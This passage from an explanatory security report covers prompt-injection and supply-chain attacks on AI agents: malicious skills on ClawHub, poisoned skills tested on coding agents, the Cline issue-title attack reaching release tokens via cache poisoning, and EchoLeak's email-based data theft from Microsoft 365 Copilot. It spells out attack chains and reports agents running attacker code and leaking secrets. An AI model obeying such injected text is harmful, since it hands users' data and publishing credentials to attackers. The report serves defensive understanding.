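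If an application warns users whenever a file's fingerprint changes, an active project may trigger warnings every day, and people will probably start approving them without reading. Applications can reduce the number of warnings by asking only about changes that affect the agent, and by treating a new start command more seriously than a spelling correction. A team can also have one person review these files before they enter the repository, so that the others don't each have to judge the same change.

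An application can compare the description a remote server sends today with the one the user approved, but it cannot see the code running on that server. The server's supplier could leave the description unchanged and start copying every refund request to someone else.

A single approval can still make sense if the user trusts whoever controls later changes. A company that runs its own MCP servers and reviews each change doesn't need to keep asking its employees to approve them. With a stranger's server, however, a single approval amounts to accepting whatever the stranger publishes next.

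For servers like that, permissions protect more reliably than repeated confirmation prompts. The Model Context Protocol maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs to guarantee that a tool can't leak data. They report that developers of autonomous agents already tend to rely on sandboxes because they find confirmation prompts disruptive. GitHub offers a read-only mode for its MCP tools, which about 17% of users turn on. In that mode, a poisoned description could still make an agent read the wrong file, but the agent couldn't use GitHub's tools to change the code.

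## Agent skills: instruction packages from public registries

Agent skills are folders of instructions that people install for particular kinds of work. A tool description explains one tool, whereas a skill sets out a whole procedure that can involve any tool the agent already has. Anthropic introduced skills in Claude Code in October 2025 and has released the format as an open standard. OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI support the same kind of folder, according to *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

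Many users get skills from public registries, where strangers publish them. In early 2026, attackers put hundreds of malicious skills on one registry, ClawHub.

### What a skill contains and when an agent reads it

The main file in a skill is called SKILL.md. It opens with metadata, including a name and a short description, and continues with instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also contain scripts and reference documents. An agent loads these parts in stages:

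1. It starts with the name and description of each installed skill in its context.
2. If a request seems to match a description, it loads the full instructions.
3. If the instructions call for a script or a reference document, it runs the script or reads the document at that point.

An agent loads a skill's main text only when a request matches the skill, which keeps the context short even when a user has installed many skills. A harmful instruction in the main text therefore stays out of the context until such a request arrives, so someone who tests the agent on other work won't see any effect.

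An agent normally runs a skill's scripts and follows its instructions with whatever access the agent has to files, accounts and the network. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became very popular in early 2026, runs on the user's computer and can execute commands, change files and send network requests. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, warns that the damage could extend to practically the entire system unless the user sandboxes the agent.

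Liu and colleagues use the term "consent gap" for the difference between what users approve and what a skill does. They cite a December 2025 demonstration in which a skill advertised as a GIF maker could download and run ransomware. Once the user had approved the skill, it needed no further permission.

### Instructions without code

*MalSkillBench* (2026) points out that an ordinary malicious software package usually runs its code when someone installs it or another program loads it. A reviewer with enough time can read that code. But a skill may contain no code, because it can rely on the agent to turn prose into commands, as the Amazon Q attack did.

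*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for summarising spreadsheets whose last step directs the agent to upload the file to an outside address, supposedly for validation. Nothing else in the folder has to be malicious. If the online shop's agent had network access and used this skill to summarise a week's refunds, it could generate the upload command itself and send the customers' data to a stranger.

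Yang and colleagues tested two scanners on skills that express harmful behaviour in ordinary language. With fixed rules alone, the scanners caught 7.5% and 11.8% of the malicious skills. Adding a language model raised the rates to 96.8% and 64.5%.

In the collection that Liu and colleagues analysed, 88.5% of skills had no scripts, though this may be an overestimate because the researchers had first removed scripts that appeared in more than one skill.

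### Flaws in 31,132 skills

A vulnerable skill has a weakness that could cause harm, even if its author meant well, while a malicious skill has an author who intends to harm the user. Liu and colleagues searched for dangerous patterns of both kinds and counted them together as vulnerabilities, so their headline figure is not a count of malicious skills.

In December 2025, researchers collected 42,447 skills from two registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They removed duplicates, very short skills, skills in other languages and skills whose source had disappeared, which left 31,132. A rule-based scanner and a set of language-model security filters then searched these for 14 patterns. If either found a match, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet reviewed the whole skill and gave a verdict.

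The system flagged 8,126 skills, or 26.1%.

| Most serious pattern in the skill | Skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| High severity, such as disguised code or the collection of passwords and keys | 1,619 | 5.2% |
| Medium severity, such as sending data to a fixed outside address | 2,522 | 8.1% |
| Low severity, such as installing other software without specifying a version | 3,985 | 12.8% |

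To measure the system's accuracy, two security researchers labelled 200 skills without seeing its results and judged 63 to be vulnerable. The system found 52 of these and wrongly flagged eight others, which gives a precision of 86.7% (the share of flagged skills that were vulnerable) and a recall of 82.5% (the share of vulnerable skills it found). Half of the false alarms were security tools, which have good reasons to access sensitive data. Allowing for sampling error and changes in the language model's verdicts, Liu and colleagues estimate that between 23% and 30% of skills are vulnerable.

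They say the high-severity patterns in 5.2% of skills strongly suggest malicious intent, but their manual review doesn't support treating that figure as a malware rate. They examined the 87 highest-risk skills and found clear signs of malice in 23. The rest could have been careless work, and clear signs of malice were probably less common among the high-severity skills they didn't review. Some malicious skills may also have been missing from the data, since 7,353 of the skills first collected no longer had a working source.

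In one of the case studies, a clearly harmful cloud backup skill with 2,847 downloads collected API keys, login settings and code-repository credentials, then sent them to an address disguised as a backup service. Users would have expected a backup skill to read files and send data.

### Testing poisoned skills on coding agents

An agent may not carry out a malicious skill's instructions. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do. In its threat model, the attacker can publish a skill but can't see the user's request, read the agent's system prompt or switch off its protections. The study assumes that the agent has already loaded the skill, so the results don't measure an ordinary user's chance of becoming a victim.

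Qu and colleagues put harmful operations in the kind of technical examples that documentation normally contains, rather than in direct orders to the agent. Agents tend to trust these examples and reuse them in their own work. A language model used 81 expert-written examples to produce a test set of 1,070 skills. The researchers then gave each agent a routine task that matched the skill.

| Agent | Model | Wrote or ran harmful code | Ran harmful code |
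|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.5% | 2.3% |
| Claude Code | GLM-4.7 | 16.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0% | 10.7% |
| OpenHands | GLM-4.7 | 33.5% | 27.1% |
| OpenHands | MiniMax-M2.5 | 27.0% | 25.5% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 3.8% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 4.2% |

*Share of 1,070 tests. More than 60% of the tests failed for technical reasons in two setups, Codex and OpenHands with MiniMax-M2.5. The researchers counted these failures as unsuccessful attacks, so the true rates there may be higher.*

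The paper's wider measure, the "bypass rate", includes cases where the agent only wrote harmful code, which a person might still catch before running it. The last column is the better measure of immediate damage.

With Claude Code and Sonnet 4.6, none of the 1,070 direct orders worked, compared with 2.3% of the disguised examples. The researchers reported this comparison only for that setup, and the orders were fairly basic.

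The agent software greatly affected how often models ran harmful code. GLM-4.7 did so in 2.4% of tests under Claude Code, which reviews permissions, and in 27.1% under OpenHands, which relied on the model's training to refuse. Qu and colleagues argue that Claude Code's protections are nearly redundant for a well-trained model, because only five attacks that Sonnet refused under Claude Code succeeded under OpenHands. But Sonnet's execution rate was more than four times as high under OpenHands. In many of the additional cases, it had apparently written the harmful code under Claude Code without running it. The two agents also differ in other ways, so the experiment can't show which protection made the difference.

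The researchers also tested the poisoned skills with the detector from *Agent Skills in the Wild*, which shares several authors with this study. The detector caught 90.7% of them. Of the 99 it missed, 27 (2.5% of the full set) also got past a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The test used only malicious skills, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the detector would have blocked.

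Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the OpenHands project received reports of related weaknesses. Qu and colleagues say the vendors confirmed four and fixed two. OpenHands added a warning to its system prompt that content from repositories is untrusted, and the model then refused all three attacks that had worked before. Three cases are too few to show that such a warning is reliable.

### The malicious skills on ClawHub

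ClawHub is the public registry for OpenClaw skills. At first it had no automated scanning, signatures or checks on the software that skills depended on, according to *SoK* (2026). Publishing a skill required a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), but not proof of identity.

The security company Koi began examining the registry in late January 2026 and published its findings on 1 February. Koi (2026) reports that 341 of the 2,857 skills were malicious and that 335 of these belonged to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The malicious skills were presented as cryptocurrency wallets, YouTube tools, automatic updaters and other things people might search for. Some had names that differed by only a letter or two from the name of ClawHub's own tool.

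Each skill's documentation said that the user had to install another program first. That program was malware that attackers hosted outside ClawHub, so the skill's own folder could look harmless. On Apple computers, the malware was Atomic Stealer, a commercial program that collects saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and login keys.

Anyone who followed the installation instructions by hand would have infected their computer, even without a model. *MalSkillBench* found the same trick in 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub (86.3%) and describes most of the sample as familiar software supply-chain abuse in a new setting. The disguised examples in Qu and colleagues' experiment are harder to notice, but attackers had little reason to use them while false installation notices worked.

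Koi also found six skills outside the main campaign. Two appeared to be working tools for betting markets but contained a hidden command that gave the attacker control of the computer when the user ran a search. Another was presented as a weather tool but sent the agent's private settings file to an outside address.

By 16 February, Koi had raised its count to 824 malicious skills, while the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills. Koi sells security software and announced its own skill scanner along with the findings, but it published the names of the original 341 skills so that others could check them. These figures don't measure how many people lost data. Download counts are little help in estimating that, since *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the attackers inflated them.

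### Why the counts differ

Researchers have published other figures besides Koi's. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of the skill ecosystem, confirmed only 76 malicious skills, mostly because the researchers ran out of time to review everything their scanner flagged. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, cites a Bitdefender estimate that about 17% of skills were malicious in the platform's first weeks.

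| Source | Malicious skills | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February | 341 of 2,857 | The whole registry at the time |
| Antiy CERT, by 5 February, in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* | At least 1,184 | Skills from twelve accounts, one of which published 677 |
| Koi, 16 February | 824 of more than 10,700 | A later and larger registry |
| *Technical Report* | 76 | Skills confirmed by hand, with copies counted separately |
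| *MalSkillBench* | 703 | Skills from public ClawHub repositories, including copies |

The registry was growing quickly, so the figures depend heavily on the date of the count. Koi counted more than twice as many malicious skills the second time, but their share of the registry fell from about 12% to under 8%.

Duplicates affect counts of malicious skills even more. When Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from the 703 skills in *MalSkillBench*, 193 remained, and they could confirm only 148 of those as malicious. A count that includes copies shows how likely users are to come across a malicious skill, but the smaller figure is a better measure of how many different attacks there are.

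Some totals also include skills that have other problems but aren't malicious. *SoK* gives a "malicious-skill rate" of 36.8% for ClawHub, about three times Koi's first figure. A rate that high looks more like the share of skills with any security flaw, which Liu and colleagues found to be 26.1% on other registries.

### ClawHub's scanning since February

ClawHub had added VirusTotal scanning by 9 February, according to *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* (Underhill, 2026). In its announcement, OpenClaw says the registry computes a fingerprint of each new skill and checks whether VirusTotal already has a record of it. If not, a language model analyses the skill's whole folder, including the instructions. ClawHub approves skills that VirusTotal classifies as harmless, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans every active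 skill daily.

Scanning addresses the registry's earlier failure to examine skills before offering them to users. It can recognise known malware and make many attacks harder. OpenClaw admits that scanning won't catch everything, especially when harmful instructions are written in ordinary language, and tells users that a clean scan doesn't prove a skill is safe.

Unit 42 later found a malicious skill that exceeded the scanners' size limits, and neither VirusTotal nor ClawHub's own scanner detected it. Unit 42 also reports that OpenClaw is working with NVIDIA to document what each skill does and to run NVIDIA's analysis tool on all of them.

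By June 2026 ClawHub had 65,175 listings, with scan results from a language model, fixed rules and VirusTotal. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared the results for 61,990 skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them, but all three flagged only 446. Most flags were ratings of "suspicious". VirusTotal rated 210 skills as malicious, and the language-model scanner rated only one as malicious.

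Xiong and Zhang then had two people review 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The language-model scanner had flagged about 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention, VirusTotal 25% and the fixed rules 22%. The reviewers also marked concerns such as privacy and financial risk, so these percentages are not malware detection rates. The sample came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an earlier archive, so it may not represent the registry.

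The tests by Yang and colleagues come closer to measuring malware detection. They used 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills, mostly from artificial test sets, and ran the detectors with up to three language models.

| Detector | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills blocked |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own fixed rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| SkillSpector, from NVIDIA | 68.7–94.2% | 7.0–22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent | 79.8–87.5% | 7.3–13.6% |
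| skill-vetter, which no registry in the study uses | 92.4–94.6% | 6.3–30.8% |

*ClawHub uses the first three detectors. The ranges show results with different language models.*

Even the best of these results would create a lot of work for reviewers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 skills on a registry are malicious. At its most accurate, skill-vetter would catch 93 of them but also block about 620 harmless ones. A phone-call skill, for example, can trigger a false alarm by sending its API key to the service that issued the key, which is how the skill logs in.

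SkillSpector warned against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills for which Yang and colleagues had results. People are likely to ignore warnings that cover nearly half a registry. ClawHub could block only clear malware and send uncertain cases to a human reviewer, but someone would have to do that work for tens of thousands of skills.

None of these studies measured whether malicious skills have become rarer on ClawHub since February. The new checks are better than none, but there isn't enough evidence to say how much safer they make users. The two registries that Liu and colleagues studied, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, still had no scanner when Yang and colleagues surveyed them.

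### Publisher identity and signatures

ClawHub shows an owner for 99.82% of its listings, but an account name doesn't prove who controls the account. The twelve accounts in Antiy's count looked like those of any new publisher. Verifying identities would make it harder for banned attackers to return under new names and would let users tell an official skill from an imitation. But a verified publisher can still be dishonest or careless, or have their account stolen.

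Signing, which Fogel recommends for chat templates, would help if someone altered a skill while copying it to another registry or after breaking into a registry's storage. It would have done little against ClawHavoc, because the attackers published their own skills and could have signed them. A signature on the folder also wouldn't have covered the malware, which the attackers told people in the documentation to download from another site.

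Reputation is a weak guide to whether a skill is safe, since Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of ClawHub listings had neither a star nor a comment. Recent updates are also a poor guide. Liu and colleagues found no significant link between a skill's vulnerability and whether it had been updated in the previous 90 days.

### Fixed versions and declared permissions

As with prompts from LangSmith's library, users can pin a skill to a version they have reviewed, so later changes don't reach them. Pinning doesn't help if the first version was malicious, and it can leave users with a flaw the publisher has already fixed.

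Pinning also covers only the files in the skill's folder, but Liu and colleagues found skills that download and run outside scripts. A reviewer would need to include the downloaded code in the pinned version or reject the skill.

Declared permissions are meant to expose skills that can do more than their purpose requires. A text-formatting skill, for example, has no obvious need for passwords. But skill authors rarely declare them. Xiong and Zhang's detector found signs that 85.06% of the readable skills on ClawHub involved privileged actions such as running commands or using the network. Of nearly 154,000 such signs, only 450 came from permissions declared in the metadata. The detector matched the rest from the text, so some may be false positives.

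Like MCP's read-only labels, declarations can be false, so the agent has to enforce them. Enforcement would have to cover commands the agent generates from the skill's prose, since limiting only the bundled scripts would not stop the spreadsheet attack.

Even enforced permissions can be too broad. The cloud backup skill needed file and network access to do its advertised job, so the agent would also have to restrict which folders the skill could read and where it could send files. In one of Qu and colleagues' tests, Codex stayed within its sandbox but changed a project's settings so that later software downloads would come from an attacker's server. The sandbox allowed the change because projects often contain such settings.

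## Cline: a GitHub issue title that reached a release pipeline

In December 2025 the makers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, set up an AI agent that automatically processed bug reports and could run commands. A malicious skill works only if someone installs it, but anyone with a GitHub account could send this agent text by reporting a bug. Two months later, someone used a credential that this setup had exposed to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program.

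### The issue-triage workflow

Cline's source code is on GitHub, where users report bugs and request features by opening an issue, a public post with a title and a description. On 21 December, Cline's maintainers automated triage, which means sorting these posts and giving a first response. They used a GitHub Actions workflow, a set of steps that GitHub runs when something happens in a repository. Teams also use workflows to test, build and release software, steps that together make up a build pipeline. Each job in a workflow runs on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine.

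The triage workflow ran Anthropic's Claude Code through an add-on called claude-code-action. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, reproduces the settings, three of which mattered:

- The stored prompt told Claude to act as first responder for the repository. It had slots for the issue's number, title and author, and GitHub filled the title slot with whatever the person had typed.
- Claude's tools could run commands, read and change files, and fetch web pages.
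- Any GitHub user could trigger the workflow. By default, the add-on accepts only people who have permission to change the repository, but Cline's maintainers had turned this restriction off.

The maintainers did limit the workflow in other ways. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident, says that the workflow could read the code and edit issues but could not change the code. The only valuable secret the agent could reach directly was the API key used to pay for Claude, and the credentials for publishing Cline were in other workflows. A reviewer looking only at the triage workflow could reasonably have concluded that a hostile issue title might waste money or mislabel a bug but could not affect a release.

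### From the title to the publishing credentials

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found a way from one workflow to the other in late December:

1. An attacker opens an issue whose title contains an instruction to install a software package, supposedly because the triage work requires it. This is an indirect prompt injection.
2. Claude installs the package. Packages can include a script that runs during installation, so the attacker's code runs before the model has a chance to examine it.
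3. The code puts altered files in the repository's cache, where workflows keep downloaded components to avoid fetching them every time.
4. Cline's nightly workflow, which publishes a test version at about 2 a.m. UTC, loads the altered files and runs the attacker's code.
5. The nightly workflow holds the tokens for publishing Cline, and the code copies them to the attacker.

A GitHub workflow cannot overwrite an existing cache entry, which should make the third step difficult. But when a cache grows beyond 10 GB, GitHub deletes the entries that nobody has used recently. An attacker can fill the cache with junk until GitHub deletes the genuine entries, then save his own under the same names. GitHub used to delete entries once a day, but in November 2025 it began deleting them immediately, which made the attack possible within a single run.

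All workflows on a repository's main branch share a cache, even those whose settings never mention caching, so a reviewer reading the triage workflow's file would have seen no connection to Cline's releases.

The nightly tokens also worked for ordinary releases. Two stores for editor extensions, the Visual Studio Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, tie each token to a publisher rather than to a single extension, and Cline used the same publisher for its nightly and ordinary versions. The npm token covered a single package, but Cline's command-line program used that package for both kinds of release. Cline's ordinary release workflow did not load the cache and required a maintainer's approval, but an attacker with the nightly tokens could have published without using that workflow.

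### Khan's test on a mirror

Khan tested the first two steps on his own copy of the repository, using his own API key. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the planted package in every attempt, though he does not say how many there were. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* quotes a later update in which Khan says he did no overt testing on Cline's own repository.

He worked out the remaining steps from Cline's workflow files and from his earlier research, in which he had used the same cache technique against other projects. His test therefore shows that a hostile title could make Claude run an attacker's code, but it didn't include taking Cline's tokens. Rizwan's post-mortem confirms that the remaining steps were possible.

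### Evidence from the real repository

Khan's mirror was public, and someone else seems to have found it. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) describes finding a deleted issue from Cline's real repository in GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. An account whose name imitated GitHub's own automation had opened the issue on 28 January, twelve days before Khan published his findings. Its title closely followed Khan's test messages. Within about five minutes, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error".

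Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly workflows failed several times in an unusual way. Khan recognised the pattern as one his own open-source cache-attack tool can leave. He thought someone had altered the cache, but he could not tell whether they had come in through the triage workflow. On 10 February he received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline.

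| Link in the path | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile title makes Claude run an attacker's code | Demonstrated on a mirror | Khan's tests |
| Someone sent such a title to the real repository | Documented | The archived issue |
| Claude ran the attacker's code there | Inferred | The title pointed to hostile code, but Bargury could not recover the script that this code fetched |
| Someone altered the nightly workflow's cache | Probable | The failed runs |
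| The attacker copied the npm token from the nightly workflow | Inferred | Cline confirms that the workflow exposed the token, but describes no record of the theft |
| Someone used the token to publish a release | Documented | Cline's advisory and post-mortem |

Bargury attributes the whole sequence to one unknown actor with "high" confidence. The dates fit, and no other explanation has appeared. But the archive doesn't connect the account to the token or to the release almost three weeks later, and according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, nobody has publicly confirmed how the theft happened. Bargury also thinks the actor was probably a bug bounty hunter, someone who looks for flaws in return for payment. The same account had recently probed a repository where the software company New Relic invited such tests. This is a reasonable guess about motive, but bug bounty hunters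 don't normally publish altered software to a company's customers.

### Five weeks of unanswered reports

Khan sent Cline a private report through GitHub on 1 January and emailed its security address the same day. He wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January, sent the chief executive a direct message on 18 January and tried email again on 7 February. The only reply he mentions is a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the triage workflow within 30 minutes. If Cline had removed it in the first week of January, no agent would have read the hostile issue of 28 January.

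Cline then began replacing its publishing tokens. It replaced those for the two extension stores, but for npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. According to Rizwan, the team saw no active tokens on npm's management page, but that page did not list the exposed one. Khan forwarded the anonymous email to Cline. On 11 February the company told him that it had replaced every publishing credential and that none of the old tokens still worked.

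### The unauthorised release of 17 February

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 and deprecated 2.3.0 at 11:30, about eight hours after it appeared, according to the OSV advisory *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026). *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. The number of people affected is unknown, since automated build systems also download packages.

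The program itself was identical to the previous release. The attacker's only changes to the package were a new version number and an installation script that installed OpenClaw, the agent whose skill registry attackers had flooded with malware a few weeks earlier. Cline compared its releases on every channel with its source code or its records of authorised releases, and found no other unauthorised version. Its editor extensions, which had more than five million installs, were unaffected.

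Cline calls the added software benign and its advisory rates the severity as low, but OSV's *Malicious code in cline (npm)* (2026) lists the same release as malicious. Likhith, who writes for the security company StepSecurity, warns that OpenClaw's background service could give an attacker lasting access to a computer. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, however, told The Hacker News (2026) that the installation did not set up or start that service, and he also considers the impact low. A low rating seems right for the code users received. But as with Amazon Q, the impact was low mainly because of the code the attacker chose. The attacker could have put a password stealer in the same script, and nothing in Cline's release process would have stopped it.

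StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release after 14 minutes. According to Likhith, earlier versions came from an automated workflow and carried a provenance attestation, a signed record that links a package to its source code and the workflow that built it. Someone published version 2.3.0 from an ordinary account, without an attestation. A developer's installation software could have rejected it for the missing attestation alone.

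### Where each control would have cut the path

Without a tool for running commands, Claude could not have installed the package, and the attack would have ended at the second step. A hostile title might still have produced a wrong label or a misleading reply. Khan recommends removing the tools for changing files as well, since triage requires neither running commands nor changing files. An example from Microsoft (2026) supports this advice. In a copy of a documentation project, an AI bot could only search files, read them and propose changes, yet an issue led it to propose a change that would have run an attacker's script in readers' browsers.

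A restricted trigger would have stopped the attack at the first step, because the workflow would have ignored the stranger's issue, but it would also have ignored most of the issues it was meant to sort. As a compromise, a maintainer could approve each outside issue before the agent processes it. This depends on the maintainer seeing the whole text, and Microsoft found instructions in parts of issues that GitHub does not display. RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, reports that the default restriction let through any GitHub App, a type of automated account that an attacker can create. Anthropic fixed this flaw on 16 January, before the hostile issue appeared in Cline's repository.

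If the nightly workflow had not used the shared cache, the attack would have stopped after the third step. The attacker could still have run code on the triage runner and stolen the Claude API key, but not the publishing tokens. Khan estimates that running without the cache adds a few minutes to each build. Cline now no longer uses the cache in any workflow that handles publishing credentials.

With short-lived publishing credentials, the registry trusts a particular workflow, which proves its identity for each release and receives permission for that release only. An attacker whose code was already running in the nightly workflow might still have requested permission from there and published immediately. But he could not have saved a token and used it on 17 February, after Cline had fixed the vulnerability.

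Cline seems to have had this protection before the attack, but it still allowed publishing with long-lived tokens. Plate (2026) infers from the release's metadata that the attacker used one of these tokens to bypass the protection. Maintainers therefore have to disable the old tokens when they adopt the new system. Cline now publishes to npm only with short-lived credentials.

The first three controls would have prevented the February release only if the attacker got the token through the triage workflow, but deleting the right token on 9 February would have prevented the release regardless of how he got it.

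### Removing the slot is not enough

Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) advises developers never to insert issue titles or comments directly into an agent's prompt, comparing the practice to the careless programming behind SQL injection. The advice is sound but limited, and developers who follow it may feel safer than they should.

RyotaK examined a triage workflow in Anthropic's Claude Code repository. Its prompt included the repository's name and the issue's number but not the issue's title or description. The agent used the number to fetch the issue through a tool, so the hostile text entered the context as a tool result. RyotaK could still make Claude follow instructions in the description, read secrets from the runner and write them into the public issue. An agent has to read an issue to sort it, so the developer can change how the text reaches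 the agent but can't keep it out.

### Later findings and vendors' fixes

RyotaK found the same open trigger as Cline's in Anthropic's example triage workflow, and says that many repositories inherited it. Anthropic's documentation called the setting a significant security risk and recommended it only for workflows with very limited permissions, such as labelling issues. RyotaK showed that even permission to edit issues could be enough for an attacker to gain access to the code. The attacker could obtain that permission through the triage workflow, wait for a trusted user to ask Claude about an issue in a second workflow, and change the issue's text before Claude fetched it. Through the second workflow, the attacker could then obtain a token with permission to change the code.

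The claude-code-action repository itself ran a similar workflow. Someone who took over that repository could have sent malicious code to every project that used the add-on. RyotaK reported the problems in January 2026, and Anthropic had fixed them by version 1.0.94. Among other changes, the add-on now ignores edits made after the workflow starts and no longer publishes a summary of Claude's work by default. RyotaK describes several rounds of fixes and new bypasses between February and April. He says he has reported around 50 flaws that let attackers bypass Claude Code's permission system, and he advises against the open trigger even for workflows with few permissions.

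Other researchers found problems that a restricted trigger would not solve. Tenable (2026) reports that when a trusted user asked claude-code-action to work on a stranger's pull request, the add-on loaded settings from the stranger's files. It would then start any MCP server those settings defined, without asking for approval. Amazon Q's extension had almost the same flaw, but here the command ran on a build machine with access to all of the workflow's secrets. Anthropic fixed the flaw in claude-code-action version 1.0.78.

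Microsoft found that, on workflows open to outsiders, Claude Code ran commands in a sandbox with secrets removed from their environment, but ran its file-reading tool outside the sandbox. A hostile issue could direct Claude to a system file that contained the API key. Microsoft's test prompt also got around the model's refusals and GitHub's scanner for leaked credentials. Anthropic blocked access to such files on 5 May, six days after Microsoft's report. Removing the command tool would therefore not have fully protected Cline's API key at the time, although it would have protected the releases.

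The weakness also affects other companies' agents. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes how Aonan Guan and colleagues from Johns Hopkins University used GitHub comments to hijack agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub.

Microsoft also counts a workflow's prompt as part of the security perimeter. It recommends the "Agents Rule of Two", which allows a workflow at most two of three capabilities. Cline's triage workflow had all three: it could process untrusted input, reach sensitive systems or secrets, and change things or communicate externally.

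The rule is useful only if the developer counts everything the agent can reach. Even if someone had moved Cline's API key out of the triage workflow, the attacker's code could still have altered the cache, and the nightly workflow would have loaded that cache while it had access to the publishing tokens. A developer who overlooked the cache might have decided that the triage workflow no longer had access to anything sensitive.

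## EchoLeak: an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose data

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, that let an outsider steal a company's data by emailing one employee. Copilot could not send email by itself, and it had no tool for running commands, which the attack on Cline had required. Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, named the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it before it became public as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June 2025.

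### Why an outsider's email can share a context with confidential files

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the material that employee can open and adds relevant passages to the model's context. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) lists the sources Copilot searches as the mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone who knows an employee's email address can add text to the material it searches by sending an email.

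Suppose the online shop uses Copilot in its office, and a manager asks what the shop has agreed with its lamp supplier about breakages. A good answer might draw on the contract, a colleague's chat message about next year's prices and the supplier's latest email. Copilot can retrieve all three because the manager has permission to read them. But her permission doesn't determine whether the supplier, who wrote the email, should influence what the model does with the chat message.

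Ravia calls the resulting failure an "LLM scope violation", a form of the confused deputy problem in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent.

The attacker also needs Copilot to retrieve the email. Many retrieval systems represent each passage and the question as points in a mathematical space and select the passages closest to the question, so a short email on one subject would match few questions. Aim Labs didn't know exactly how Copilot's search worked, but it wrote one long email with sections on many ordinary office subjects. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics, but he gives no success rate.

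### From the inbox to the attacker's server

A web address can carry data as well as a location, and a web server can record the full address of every request it receives. If Copilot's answer contains an address on the attacker's server with a confidential figure at the end, any program that opens the address sends the figure to the attacker, even if the server sends nothing back.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the attack from published material. Their paper and Ravia's account describe five stages.

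| Stage | Boundary | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | A classifier that screens content for prompt injections before the model receives it | The email read like a request to its human recipient |
| An employee asks a question | Separation of outside email from internal data | Copilot put both in the same context |
| The model writes an answer | Separation of the email's author from the private data | The model followed the email and put sensitive information into a web address |
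| Copilot checks the answer | A filter that removes links to outside sites | The filter did not recognise every valid way of writing a link or an image |
| The browser displays the answer | A list of sites from which the page may load images | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch an outside address on request |

The address in the answer pointed to an image, which the employee's browser loaded automatically, without a click. The browser contacted the Teams service, which then contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address. The employee would have seen a broken image at most. The email also contained an instruction not to mention the email, so Copilot's answer did not cite it as a source.

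Aim Labs reached this version in steps. An earlier one produced a link that the employee had to click. Another loaded an image through SharePoint, but only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The researchers had to search for gaps in the link filter and the image list, and they found one using the Teams service that required no action from the victim.

"Zero-click" is accurate in that sense, but someone still had to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email. Ravia says the attack doesn't rely on specific victim behaviour, which seems fair for a company whose staff use Copilot regularly.

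### Why read access was enough

A reviewer checking Copilot's tools would have found none for sending data to a stranger. The data left through the chat window, which most people would regard as a display rather than an internet connection. Requiring a person to approve each tool call would not have helped, because displaying an answer is not a tool call. Willison (2025) treats EchoLeak as another case of his "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out.

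According to Ravia, the attack could leak anything in the model's context, including the chat history and the files Copilot had retrieved. It did not give the outsider access to the whole company archive. As Aim Labs describes it, the outsider would get whatever the employee's questions had brought into the context, such as a holiday policy or a takeover plan.

The sources disagree about how new EchoLeak was. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production AI system, while Willison describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia makes the narrower, more defensible claim that earlier attacks either required the user to direct the chatbot to a malicious source or could extract only very restricted data.

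### Severity, fix and customer impact

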